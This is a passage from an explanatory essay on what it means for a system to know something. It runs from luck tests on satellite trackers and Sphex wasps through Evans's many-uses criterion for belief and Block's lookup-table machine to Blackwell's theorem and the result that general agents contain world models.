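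| Tracker | Success with the satellite at 3 | Success over all ten positions | Aim differs when the satellite has moved | Aim differs when it has not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Always aims at 3 | 100% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Listens | 95% | 95% | 99% | 10% |

If the satellite is at 3 and all three trackers happen to aim there, their transmissions are equally successful, but only the listening tracker passes the test. The guessing tracker changes its aim very often, but it does so just as often when the satellite hasn't moved. Unlike in Flint's transplant test, the satellite moves before the tracker starts, so the test checks whether the tracker would have settled somewhere else.

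Moses's knowledge of preconditions principle is stricter. Take the rule "aim at a position only if the satellite is there". The guessing tracker breaks this rule in 90% of runs, so when it aims at 3, it doesn't know that the satellite is at 3, even if the satellite is there. The listening tracker breaks the rule in only 5% of runs, but if its state is the same when it is right as when it is wrong, it doesn't know where the satellite is in the other 95% either. An engineer could avoid this by making the tracker send a message only when it receives an identification code that never comes from the wrong direction. The tracker would send fewer messages, but whenever it sent one, it would know where the satellite was.

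### Choosing the range

Both parts of the test depend on which situations count as nearby and how probable each one is. If the satellite is at position 3 on 96% of passes, the tracker that always aims there succeeds 96% of the time, slightly more often than the one that listens. It still fails on responsiveness, because its aim would not change if the satellite moved. But if the satellite never moves, there is no nearby situation in which its position is different, so responsiveness can't be tested. Under Moses's definition, if the satellite is at position 3 in every possible run, even the guessing tracker knows that it is there, including on the nine occasions in ten when it aims somewhere else.

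Henry's barn has the same problem. Suppose the county has one real barn and 20 fakes. If he could equally well have stopped at any of them, he would have been right about 5% of the time. If we count only the place where he did stop, he would have been right every time. If we include the whole state, with 1,980 real barns and the same 20 fakes, he would have been right 99% of the time. Henry and the barn are the same in all three calculations. Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, note that how much safety requires depends partly on what we hold fixed when we imagine the nearby cases. One common version holds fixed the way the person formed the belief, but "by looking at a barn" and "by looking at something that looks like a barn" both describe what Henry did.

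The definition must also specify how high the success rate has to be. Weatherson argues that this depends on what the person is trying to find out, how much it matters to get it right, and how hard it would be to learn more. Someone planning a meal may have fairly good evidence that a guest has no peanut allergy, but shouldn't rely on it if a mistake could kill the guest. Weatherson identifies a precursor of this view in Philo of Larissa, a head of Plato's Academy who died around 83 BCE. Philo held that the evidence needed for acting varies with what is at stake, though he probably did not say the same of knowledge.

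On a view like this, whether the listening tracker knows where the satellite is could depend on how bad a failure would be. Suppose that waiting for another reading would raise its success rate from 95% to 99% but carry a penalty of 2 units. If the penalty for a lost message is 100 units, the expected penalty is 5 for sending now and 3 for waiting, so the tracker should wait. If the penalty for a lost message is 10 units, the expected penalties are 0.5 and 2.1, so it should send now. The tracker's readings are the same in both cases, but it would know where the satellite was only in the second. This fits an action-based definition quite well, since such a definition already refers to the system's goals. But it means that one could not tell whether a machine knew something without first learning how bad its failures were.

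### The home run

Some philosophers of action hold that a person who does something intentionally must know that they are doing it. Pavese's *Knowledge, Action, and Defeasibility* (2021) defends a related "knowledge-centered psychology", on which whatever defeats someone's ability to do something intentionally also defeats the knowledge behind it. Shepherd and Carter argue against the knowledge requirement with the example of a great baseball batter who intends to hit the ball out of the field, believes that he is doing so, swings with excellent control, and hits a home run. They say he did it intentionally but didn't know that he was doing it, because even the best batters usually fail.

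Home runs are rare enough that someone could call them luck, so Shepherd and Carter switch to the base hit, where the batter only has to hit the ball and reach first base safely. In 2003 Albert Pujols got a hit in 35.9% of his official at bats, against a major league average of 26.3%. Practice and talent explain the difference. Shepherd and Carter conclude that intentional action tolerates much more failure in similar circumstances than knowledge does. They make the same point about everyday actions, such as cracking an egg without spilling any down the side of the bowl, which a person may often fail to do.

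Their argument doesn't depend on safety. They point out that Ernest Sosa's theory requires knowledge to come from a highly reliable ability to form true beliefs. If they had to give a number, they would say the ability should be right about 90% of the time, far more often than Pujols got a hit.

Defenders of the knowledge requirement had already replied to Donald Davidson's older example of a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies without being confident that he is succeeding. Michael Thompson compared this to buying a lottery ticket. He also held that what people know is what they are in the middle of doing, whether or not they finish it. Shepherd and Carter reply that if eventual success made no difference, there would be no reason to mention lotteries. Will Small required the person to know that success would be no accident, and held that failure would have to be some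 sort of accident. That excludes the lottery ticket, but it also excludes a batter's hit, since making an out is not an accident.

Pavese's more flexible answer is that the batter needs to know only that swinging in this way is likely enough to work. Shepherd and Carter object with two imaginary basketball players. Ticha makes half of a certain kind of shot but thinks her chances are about 25%. Marcus makes 35% of his shots and is sure that every one will go in. Both are wrong about their chances, and both sometimes score on purpose. The objection works against any requirement that people judge their odds accurately, though Pavese could reply that the knowledge lies in how the players adjust their throws, not in what they think of their chances.

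The batter's case also shows a fault in the persistence part of the luck test. Suppose his estimate of where the ball is going is correct 19 times in 20, but he still makes an out nearly two times in three because hitting is difficult and fielders are in the way. If knowledge requires success in most nearby situations, he doesn't know where the ball is going, which is absurd. His swing follows the ball closely, and he would hardly ever hit it with his eyes shut. We should instead count how often his estimate matches the path of the ball. Counting matches gives the same result as counting successes for the satellite trackers, because a message gets through exactly when the aim is right, but a very different result for the batter. To count his matches, we first have to work out what his estimate is about, which we couldn't learn from his results alone.

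## Actions that succeed by hardwiring

If something touches a newborn baby's cheek, the baby turns towards it and opens its mouth. This rooting reflex helps the baby find the nipple. The baby turns left for a touch on the left and right for a touch on the right, so it passes both parts of the luck test. Turning also works for a reason, since babies that turned the right way presumably fed better and left more descendants. By the action-guidance definition, the baby knows which side the nipple is on.

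Many people would hesitate to say that a rooting baby has knowledge, because evolution hardwired the reflex and the baby does not revise it. The baby also turns towards a finger or the corner of a blanket, but these mistakes can't be the whole problem, since a reflex that never misfired would still be a reflex. The baby scores zero on Flint's transplant test because the reflex works equally well with any mother, but a kart also got no credit on that test for learning how its own tires grip.

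### The wasp that repeated itself

The best-known example of hardwiring in cognitive science is the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes inside as if to check, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. In a version Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while the wasp is inside. The wasp brings it back to the threshold and goes in to check again, and on one occasion she did this forty times. Dennett and the writer Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

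Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the evidence and found it had been mixed from the beginning. The French naturalist Henri Fabre devised the test and published it in 1879. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated it, as did Baerends, Teschner and Brockmann in the twentieth century, some of them with wasps that hunt caterpillars or grasshoppers.

| Who moved the prey | What the wasps did |
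|---|---|
| Fabre | In some colonies they kept checking, one of them forty times. In another colony of the same species, they began to drag the cricket straight in after a few trials. |
| The Peckhams | One wasp, tested on three days, dragged the prey straight in after four, four and seven repeats. |
| Baerends | The wasps repeated the check up to 20 times before they dragged the prey in. |
| Teschner | Wasps of another species stopped after three or four repeats. |
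| Brockmann | Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated the check all 15 times, 10 broke off and dragged the prey in, 5 gave up looking for it, and 4 did not finish for other reasons. |

Wooldridge probably took the story from a 1931 book that reports both Fabre's result and the Peckhams' in the same paragraph, but he left out the Peckhams'. He also left out Fabre's name, which made the story hard to check. The repeated visits may serve a purpose. Some wasps go inside to turn round, and Brockmann thought repositioning the prey almost certainly helps keep it from getting stuck in the entrance.

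Baerends also found that these wasps can look after several nests at once. A female visits a nest without bringing food, and how many caterpillars she brings afterwards depends on how big the larva is and how much food is left. Baerends showed this by changing the contents of artificial plaster nests. One visit affected what the wasp did for the rest of that day and even the next, so she stores something about each nest and acts on it later, which is more than a reflex does. But as far as these experiments show, she uses what she stores only to stock the nest.

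### One belief, many uses

In his 1981 essay *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (reprinted in José Luis Bermúdez's 2006 anthology *Philosophy of Psychology*), the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a way to tell such states from beliefs. He compared a rat that avoids a food because it once made the rat ill with a man who believes the food is poisonous. The rat shows its state only by not eating the food. The man can also stop someone else from eating it, give it to an enemy or use it to kill himself. If he believes that small doses make people immune to a poison, he may eat a little every day. Evans concluded that a belief must be "at the service of many distinct projects", and that other beliefs must affect how it influences each one. The man can also come to his belief in many ways, such as by reading a label.

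In the notation used for the robot vacuum, π(m, g) is the action a system takes in state m when it has goal g. The rat's state affects its action for only one goal, while the man's state affects his for many, and in each case his action succeeds partly because the food is poisonous. Whyte varied Anna's desires to find the content of her belief about the cookies. Evans uses the same variation to decide whether she has a belief at all.

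Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, says we would have a reason to talk about what the rat believes if it kept its young away from the poison, moved some to a rival's feeding place and put some in the experimenter's tea. As things are, saying that the rat believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to saying that the food made it ill and that it now avoids the food.

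Evans was mainly concerned with grammar. Speakers of a language follow rules that they cannot state, and some linguists say that they know these rules "tacitly". Evans replied that such a state is useful only for speaking and understanding the language, so it is not a belief. Stich had made a similar point about inference in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), where he called beliefs "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can lead to almost any other given the right additional beliefs. Suppose you come to believe that if a certain grammatical rule holds, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also believe that the rule holds, you will probably conclude that he is mistaken, but you won't draw that conclusion if your brain merely uses the rule to process sentences.

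Stich called states of this second kind subdoxastic, which means "below belief". Another of his examples comes from experiments in which Bela Julesz showed people two identical grids of 100 by 100 random black and white dots, one to each eye. When Julesz shifted a patch of dots sideways in one grid, people saw the patch in front of the rest or behind it, but they couldn't say why. Their visual systems must have registered the shift, but this led only to beliefs about depth and perhaps a few other things about how the scene looked. Someone who had read about the shift could have used the information in many other ways.

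Stich also expected people to be able to report their beliefs, which no rat can do. He thought this was part of the ordinary concept of belief. In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1979), he argued that the title question is moot because the dispute is about whether that concept properly applies to animals, not what animals are like. The requirement that a state have many uses is easier to apply to a physical system, since it concerns only what the state can lead to.

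John Campbell objected that some ordinary knowledge has few uses, such as knowledge of the plot of *Bleak House*. Wright answers that even this knowledge can lead to different actions as a person's other beliefs and desires change, because the person can tell the truth about the plot, lie about it or keep quiet. That seems right, but it shows that the number of uses depends heavily on language, which makes it hard to compare people with animals. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* makes the related argument that the states we express in words are less well integrated than we suppose and our other states better integrated, so both meet the standard imperfectly.

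### Spoiling the reward

Evans thought that the rat's state had only one effect, but an experiment that the psychologists Adams and Dickinson published in the same year suggests that it can have more. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, summarise it:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets.
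2. One group of rats then ate pellets and became ill from an injection of lithium chloride. After several such pairings, they ate fewer pellets. A second group also had pellets and injections, but at separate times.
3. The experimenters tested both groups with the lever, but pressing no longer produced any pellets. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less.

Because no pellets arrived in the third step, the rats could not learn there that pressing now led to something nasty, and had to rely on what they had already learned. A link between seeing the lever and pressing it, built up by past rewards, would have been as strong as before. Pressing less requires combining two facts, that pressing produces pellets and that the pellets are now bad. This goes beyond Evans's description, because the rat's dislike of the food affects how it treats a lever as well as what it eats.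 It still falls far short of using the food to poison a rival.

Later experiments complicated this result. In some, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution and then became ill once. They pressed less in the test only if they had tasted the solution again after the illness. Robert Rescorla, however, found that rats worked less for a food paired with illness even without tasting it again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that an action's closeness to the reward mattered, so they trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Half pressed a lever and then pulled a chain, and the other half did the reverse. After training with water, the rats had one session in which the sequence earned sugar solution. Eight received the injection immediately afterwards, and eight received it six hours later, a delay that earlier work had shown did not reduce the sugar's value.

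In the session with sugar, all the rats performed both actions at similar rates, between 5.5 and 6.9 times a minute on average. The next day, when there was no reward, the rats that had become ill immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but they performed the first action just as often. In another experiment, every rat had its injection immediately, and half then tasted the sugar again. The rats that tasted it again performed the first action less often, but tasting it made no further difference to how often they performed the second.

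The rats that hadn't tasted the sugar again were rather like someone who knows the milk has gone off, walks to the fridge for it anyway, and stops on seeing the carton. Only one of their two actions took account of the illness. Researchers can use the same procedure to detect actions that aren't affected by what an animal knows, by spoiling the reward, checking that the animal no longer wants it, and seeing which actions continue. Such an action may be a reflex or a fixed habit. The rats' behavior also suggests that having many uses is a matter of degree, since the same state can be available to one action and not yet to another.

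### A maze without food

In 1930, Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik studied the opposite case, in which an animal has knowledge but no use for it. They put three groups of hungry rats in a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end. Another never did, and Macmillan's *Latent Learning* shows that these rats made only slightly fewer errors over 17 days. The third group found food only from day 11 onwards, and until then did about as badly as the second. On day 12, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, these rats did as well as those that had found food every day.

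A rat can learn from a single meal that there is food at the end of the maze, but it can hardly learn every turn that way. So the rats must have learned most of the layout during the ten days without food. Tolman called this latent learning. Ormrod (2008) treats it as a case of learning that does not change behaviour.

On day 10 the rats seem to have known the layout, since they needed only a reason to use it. But they were wandering about much like rats that had learned nothing, so on a strict reading of the dependence condition they did not know it. We could instead require that the system's actions *would* depend on the state if its goal changed. The maze case also suggests a way to judge whether a state is ready enough to guide action, which is to change only the system's goal and keep the rest of the system the same.

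This also separates two cases for which the transplant test gave the same result. The crew of the doomed ship would have used their chart if they had wanted to reach the harbour. The go-kart that saved its sensor readings would not have used them for any goal, because nothing in it reads the hard drive. So the crew knew the coast, but the go-kart did not know the track. But the revised condition applies only to systems that can have more than one goal. It means little for a thermostat, and it is hard to say what other goal we could give even the wasp.

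### Did evolution do the learning?

One could reply that a reflex is also knowledge, but that the species acquired it instead of the individual. Babies root because rooting worked for their ancestors, just as a rat presses a lever because pressing worked last week. Dennett made this point in objecting to Dretske's learning requirement, and teleosemantics gives it some support.

One possible answer, from Ned Block's work on machine intelligence, is that the intelligence behind a prepared response belongs to whoever prepared it. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives the example of someone who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The player seems brilliant, but the brilliance belongs to the grandmasters. Natural selection prepared the baby's response, however, and it doesn't know anything, so if we don't credit the baby, there is nobody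 else to credit.

Block doesn't think an outside origin is enough to disqualify a machine from being intelligent. If engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is even if our parents did a great deal to produce it. So supporters of inherited knowledge seem right that it doesn't matter when the learning took place. A bird could in principle be born with a map of its migration route and use it to fly south, return, and find its way after a storm. This map would pass Evans's test, while a habit the bird learned yesterday might fail it.

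The rooting reflex fails to count as knowledge because it has only one use and because the baby can't correct it the way the wasp corrects her record of a nest. Natural selection could correct it, but only over many generations, so if anything learned, it was the whole line of ancestors. We could treat that line as one system that has found out where nipples are, just as Moses's cash machine knew the customer's balance only if we counted the guard as part of it. It wouldn't follow that each baby has found this out.

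### A table for every situation

A reflex is a table with very few entries. In his paper, Block imagines a machine that uses an enormous table to hold typed conversations for up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and repeats the process.

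Block's machine replies sensibly to whatever anyone types, but he says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees that the machine is not intelligent, but argues that its use of language shows this, not its internal processes.

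Block extends the example to a robot with a body. Suppose its eyes, like a camera, deliver pictures made of a limited number of black and white dots, and its other senses are similarly limited. The robot can then receive only finitely many sequences of inputs in any fixed length of time. Programmers could in principle list an action for each sequence, so that the robot behaved in every situation as an intelligent person would.

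This robot would pass the many-projects test, at least from the outside. If it read that some berries were poisonous, it would avoid them, warn its friends, or serve them to an enemy, depending on what had happened to it before. If someone then convinced it that the label was wrong, it would change its behavior, because the table would include that sequence of events too. Spoiling a reward would also change its behavior, just as it does in rats.

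Evans's essay suggests how we could still tell the difference. He imagined a language whose ten names and ten predicates form 100 sentences. A speaker might understand them through 100 separate dispositions, or through 20 states, one for each word, that work in pairs. Both speakers would give the same answers. But if the second speaker forgot a name, they would no longer understand any of the ten sentences containing it, whereas damage to one of the first speaker's dispositions would affect only one sentence.

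In a person, one belief about the berries helps to produce the warning, the avoidance and the murder, and removing that belief would change all three. In the robot, erasing one entry changes only what it does after one exact history, and no single part of the table does what the belief does. Someone could object that reading the label moved the robot into one branch of its table, which affects everything it does from then on. If we count being in that branch as a state, the robot has a state that serves many projects. To rule this out, the definition would have to require one identifiable part or process that several actions share, and anyone applying it would have to look inside the machine.

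Block's table could not fit in any real machine. He considers a rough calculation that assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences in an hour's conversation. This gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, and that clever shortcuts might make a smaller version work for short tests. But size matters a great deal when judging what an actual machine knows, because a machine that copes with many goals in many situations, including ones its makers never considered, has too little room to store a separate answer for each. It must be reusing something, although we may not be able to tell what from its behaviour alone.

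## Systems that can pursue many goals

Several theorems help show what a machine must contain if it can pursue many goals. Each applies to machines that can succeed at every goal in some large set, rather than at just one. A doorstop, an ordinary thermostat or a lucky guesser cannot do this.

### Which source is more useful?

The oldest of these theorems, by the statistician David Blackwell, compares two sources of information. In an invented example, with numbers from QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, half of all days are wet. Every evening a forecaster says "wet", "dry" or "unsure" about the next day. A newspaper prints the forecast but has room only for "wet" or "dry", so when the forecaster is unsure the editor tosses a coin.

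| Next day | Forecaster says "wet" | "unsure" | "dry" | Newspaper says "wet" | "dry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 60% | 30% | 10% | 75% | 25% |
| Dry | 10% | 30% | 60% | 25% | 75% |

Someone who only has to guess the next day's weather will be right 75% of the time with either source, because on unsure nights the guess is a coin toss whether the source or the person makes it.

Now suppose that Ben gains 1 unit if he hangs out his washing on a dry day and loses 4 if rain soaks it. He should hang it out only if the chance of a dry day is above 80%. When the forecaster says "dry", the chance is 86%, and Ben gains 0.1 units a day on average by following the forecasts. When the newspaper's forecast is "dry", the chance is only 75%, so he should never hang out his washing because of it, and the newspaper is useless to him.

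The newspaper is never more useful than the forecaster, because anyone who hears the forecaster could produce a report just like the newspaper's by tossing a coin on nights when the forecaster is unsure. Statisticians call the newspaper a garbling of the forecaster, meaning a copy degraded by noise that carries no further information about the weather. Blackwell's theorem adds the converse, that if one source is at least as useful as another for every decision, whatever the stakes, then the second must be a garbling of the first.

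The converse is harder to prove. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) proved it only for cases with two possible states of the world, such as wet and dry, and left the general case open. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) credited Sherman and Stein with proving it for sources with a finite number of possible reports, and gave a new proof without that restriction.

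The theorem leaves many pairs of sources unranked. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this kind of ranking a partial order. Suppose Ben's neighbour says "dry" before 40% of dry days and never before a wet one. She is better than the newspaper for the washing, because Ben can trust her completely when she says "dry". But she is worse for guessing the weather, since someone who relies on her will be right only 70% of the time. The number of bits doesn't show that the newspaper is better for guessing, since the neighbour carries 0.24 bits about the weather and the newspaper only 0.19.

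Blackwell's ordering partly answers Flint's question about how a rock differs from an alien artifact full of deep facts. Its ranking of sources doesn't depend on what a particular finder wants, because it covers every goal a finder could have. But the theorem assumes a reader who can work out the probabilities from any report without effort. If someone could draw a chart from ten thousand hours of film shot from passing ships, the film ranks at least as high as the chart, even for a captain with only an hour to study it. The go-kart's unread hard drive would also rank very high, because the theorem describes what a perfect reader could do with a record rather than what any system does with it.

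### A memory for tasks not yet known

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth considers a regulator that receives information in two rounds. It first sees some data about the system it has to regulate and keeps something in memory. Later information then determines which task, or "game," it faces, and it has to act using only that information and its memory.

Suppose Ben hears the forecaster in the evening, writes himself a note, and forgets everything else by morning. If his only possible task is to guess the weather, he needs only two possible notes, "wet" and "dry". If he may also have to decide about the washing, his note must distinguish "dry" from "unsure", because he should hang out the washing only if the forecast was "dry". If he may also face a task worth doing only when he is at least 80% sure of rain, his note must distinguish "wet" from "unsure" as well. He never needs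 to write down the forecaster's tone of voice if it has no bearing on the weather. The best short note therefore amounts to the chance of rain, which is 86%, 50% or 14%.

Wentworth proves this in general, under four conditions:

- The regulator acts as well as anyone could with its information.
- The information arrives in at least two rounds, so the regulator has to store some of it.
- The regulator stores as little as it can without doing worse.
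- The set of tasks is rich enough. If two pieces of early data justify different probabilities about the system, the best action must differ between them for at least one possible task.

The proof has two halves:

1. Take two pieces of early data that justify the same probabilities. The best strategy is the same after both, so a memory that distinguished them would store more than it needs.
2. Take two that justify different probabilities. Some task calls for different actions after each, so a memory that didn't distinguish them would sometimes lead to a worse choice.

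The memory's states therefore correspond one to one with the probabilities that the data justify. Unlike in Conant and Ashby's theorem, a constant can't count as a model here unless the early data contain no information about the system.

The two halves of the theorem need different conditions. A regulator that stores unnecessary information would violate the first half but not the second, because its memory would still hold everything relevant. The second half requires perfect decisions. If Ben sometimes hangs out his washing when he shouldn't, his note may not distinguish "dry" from "unsure". The theorem also doesn't determine how the memory stores the probabilities. Ben could leave himself a red, white or blue pebble, and nobody who found it could tell what it meant without seeing what he did next.

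### Reading a model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) allow the agent to make mistakes and show how someone who sees only its choices could work out how its environment behaves.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. For every state s, action a and next state s′, there is a fixed probability P that taking a in s leads to s′. The agent always sees which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities, with a limit on the error.

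The simplest goals are to reach some state, or to take some action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also require several sub-goals in order, or offer a choice of such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot can deal with a faulty machine either by carrying out a fixed series of repairs, each with the right result, or by finding an engineer and raising the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

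The agent is a policy. It has a failure rate δ for goals up to depth n if its chance of success on each of those goals is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. For example, if the best possible robot would succeed at a goal 60% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 has to succeed at least 54% of the time. The definition requires only competence, so the agent doesn't have to be rational in any deeper sense, and it doesn't matter how it was built or trained.

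To find one probability, an observer gives the agent a goal that amounts to a bet. Suppose a robot vacuum sometimes gets over a raised door sill when it drives forward and sometimes rolls back, and the observer wants to know how often it gets over. The observer sets it this goal, for some number k:

- Either drive forward now, then make ten attempts at the sill, of which at most k succeed;
- or turn now, then make ten attempts at the sill, of which more than k succeed.

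The vacuum can always return to the sill for another attempt, and it can't change how many attempts succeed. It can only choose the likelier alternative, and its first move shows which one it chose. Suppose it actually gets over the sill 70% of the time.

| k | Chance that at most k succeed | Chance that more than k succeed | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Turn |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Turn |
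| 7 | 62% | 38% | Drive forward |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Drive forward |

As the observer raises k from 0, a perfect agent turns at every value below 7 and drives forward from 7 on. The observer concludes that about seven attempts in ten succeed. The switch always comes at the median number of successes, so more attempts give a finer estimate. The observer recovers the whole model by repeating this for every state, action and next state.

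If the agent is less competent, the point where it switches gives a less precise estimate of the probability. With δ = 0.5, the vacuum may take the worse alternative whenever it is at least half as likely as the better one. It could then do either at k = 6 and k = 7, so the switch could come at 6, 7 or 8. The observer still learns that the probability is roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

Richens and colleagues prove that for goals up to depth n, the error in the estimate is never more than

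√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, this gives:

| Maximum goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 51 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 501 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| 51 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 451 | 0.9 | 0.105 |

The last row is perhaps the most surprising. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success must still reflect the probability as closely as a much more reliable agent does, provided it maintains that level over much longer goals.

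This also deals with lucky guesses. The traveller who guesses at the fork has to be lucky only once, but a vacuum that tossed a coin for each first move would give the right answer for every k from 0 to 9 about once in a thousand times. It would get three such probabilities right less than once in a billion times, and an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 of them.

The guarantee is weakest for rare events. If P is 0.001, then with n = 51 and δ = 0.1 the error can be as large as 0.0067, almost seven times P itself. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not learn about unlikely transitions. The assumption that the agent can always get from any state to any other also excludes irreversible events. A robot vacuum that breaks when it falls downstairs can't try again, so the theorem doesn't cover such falls, even though knowing about them matters most to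 the vacuum's survival.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The formula gives no useful limit when n = 1. Richens and colleagues wanted to know whether this was a weakness of their proof or a fact about short-sighted agents, so they studied an agent that chooses perfectly but whose goals concern only the next step. They proved that nobody could infer a limit on any of the probabilities from its choices.

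Suppose the vacuum has to be in the kitchen at the next step, and it turns left. An observer can infer that turning left is at least as likely to get it there as any other action, but not how likely that is. Turning left would also meet this condition in a world where every action had the same effects, and in such a world the chance of ending up in the kitchen could be anything from 0 to 1.

This agent may still know a good deal by the action-guidance definition. It reliably picks the best action for every next-step goal, and its choices succeed because of how the house is laid out. It doesn't need a world model, since it never has to compare the probabilities of two quite different outcomes. Deeper goals require that comparison.

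This bears on an old dispute in robotics. As Richens and colleagues describe it, Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from a loop of perceiving and acting without any internal representation. The proportional heating controller, which keeps no record of the weather, works roughly like that. Richens and colleagues conclude that this approach cannot produce agents capable of pursuing long sequences of goals, and that training agents with that ability must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model.

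### Testing the method

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. For each amount, they trained ten agents on different random movements and averaged the results. They used a simpler method than the one in the proof and gave the agents goals of depth 10 to 600.

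With goals of depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.066 for those with 10,000. With goals of depth 50, it fell from 0.157 to 0.034. Increasing the depth to 600 reduced the error for the more experienced agents only to 0.031, presumably because what the agents had learned, rather than the questions, then limited accuracy.

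These agents did not meet the theorem's main assumption. They failed completely at some goals no matter how much experience they had, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the formula gave no guarantee. The method still worked because the agents did well on average. The average error was also smaller for agents that could handle deeper goals, and it shrank with depth at about the rate in the formula.

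The experiment is weaker evidence for the main claim, however, because each agent explicitly learned a model of its environment and planned with it. Recovering the probabilities from the agents' choices alone was an achievement, but the agents were already known to have models. The test didn't include agents trained without a model, which are the ones the argument with Brooks is about.

### Random choices and hidden states

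*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions: that the agent never chooses at random and that it always sees which state it is in.

For agents that choose at random, the observer uses the probability of each first move to find the value of k beyond which the agent always favours the "at most k" alternative. For these agents, the failure rate must be below one half. An agent that always tosses a coin between the two alternatives has a chance of success equal to the average of the two, which is at least half the better one. It can therefore have a failure rate of 0.5 while the observer learns nothing from its choices.

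The estimate is also less accurate. For P = 0.5, goals of depth 51 and δ = 0.1, the formula in Cifuentes's paper allows an error of 0.19 instead of 0.105. Randomness can replace some understanding, but not all of it. Cifuentes compares this with tests for prime numbers, where a well-known randomised test needs only simple facts about arithmetic, but a deterministic test that is guaranteed to be efficient relies on deeper mathematics.

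More strangely, the theorem still holds when all states are hidden, so that the agent can't tell them apart. A vacuum that sees nothing would still have to reflect how often it gets over the sill. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof require almost no skill. A vacuum moving at random will eventually reach the sill ten times, and it isn't penalised for taking a long time. It will never know that it has reached the sill or achieved its goal, but it only has to make the right first move, and it needs the odds of getting over the sill to choose that move.

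A vacuum with no sensory input could hardly have learned those odds, so someone would have had to build them in. The theorem describes what a competent agent's policy must reflect, whatever the source, so it covers both inherited and learned knowledge.

Cifuentes suggests two changes that might make the result fail. If the agent had to succeed quickly, moving at random would no longer be good enough. And if each goal concerned what the agent observes rather than the true state of the world, an agent to which everything looked the same would need no model. He leaves open how much of the world could be recovered from an agent good only at such goals.

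Cifuentes also simplifies the questions. The goal with ten attempts at the sill combines 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures, but he shows that goals with two alternatives are enough, such as "either succeed once or fail m times in a row". Suppose the vacuum gets over a higher sill only 20% of the time. Seven failures in a row have a 21% chance, and eight have a 17% chance. A perfect agent therefore prefers the failures when m is 7 and the single success when m is 8. From this switch, the observer can work out that the probability is between about 0.19 and 0.20. With these questions, the error also shrinks faster as the goals get longer, roughly in proportion to log n / n instead of 1/√n.

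### New goals or new surroundings

An agent that can pursue many goals in one environment may still fail if the environment changes. According to Richens and colleagues, Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model, which includes what causes what.

Suppose the light and the fan in a bathroom always come on together because the fan's circuit switches on the light. To pursue any goal in this house, the vacuum needs to know only that the two come on together. It would do just as well if it believed that the light's circuit switched on the fan. But if someone disconnects the fan, only an agent that knows the fan's circuit switches on the light can predict that the light will stay off. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

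### A model in the policy

The word "contain" in the title should be read narrowly, because Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that the policy encodes a model. They haven't shown that the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else, and they make no claim about what the agent knows.

An outsider can work out from the vacuum's first moves that it gets over the sill about 70% of the time, but perhaps nothing inside the vacuum corresponds to that number. Similarly, anyone with a map can work out every train's average speed from a railway timetable, although the timetable lists no speeds and the station staff never use any. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, remarks that the meaning of "world model" is still surprisingly ambiguous, and that people apply the term to video generators, learned simulators and even policies. Zhu's definition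 requires a learned representation, whereas Richens and colleagues require only that an outsider be able to calculate the probabilities.

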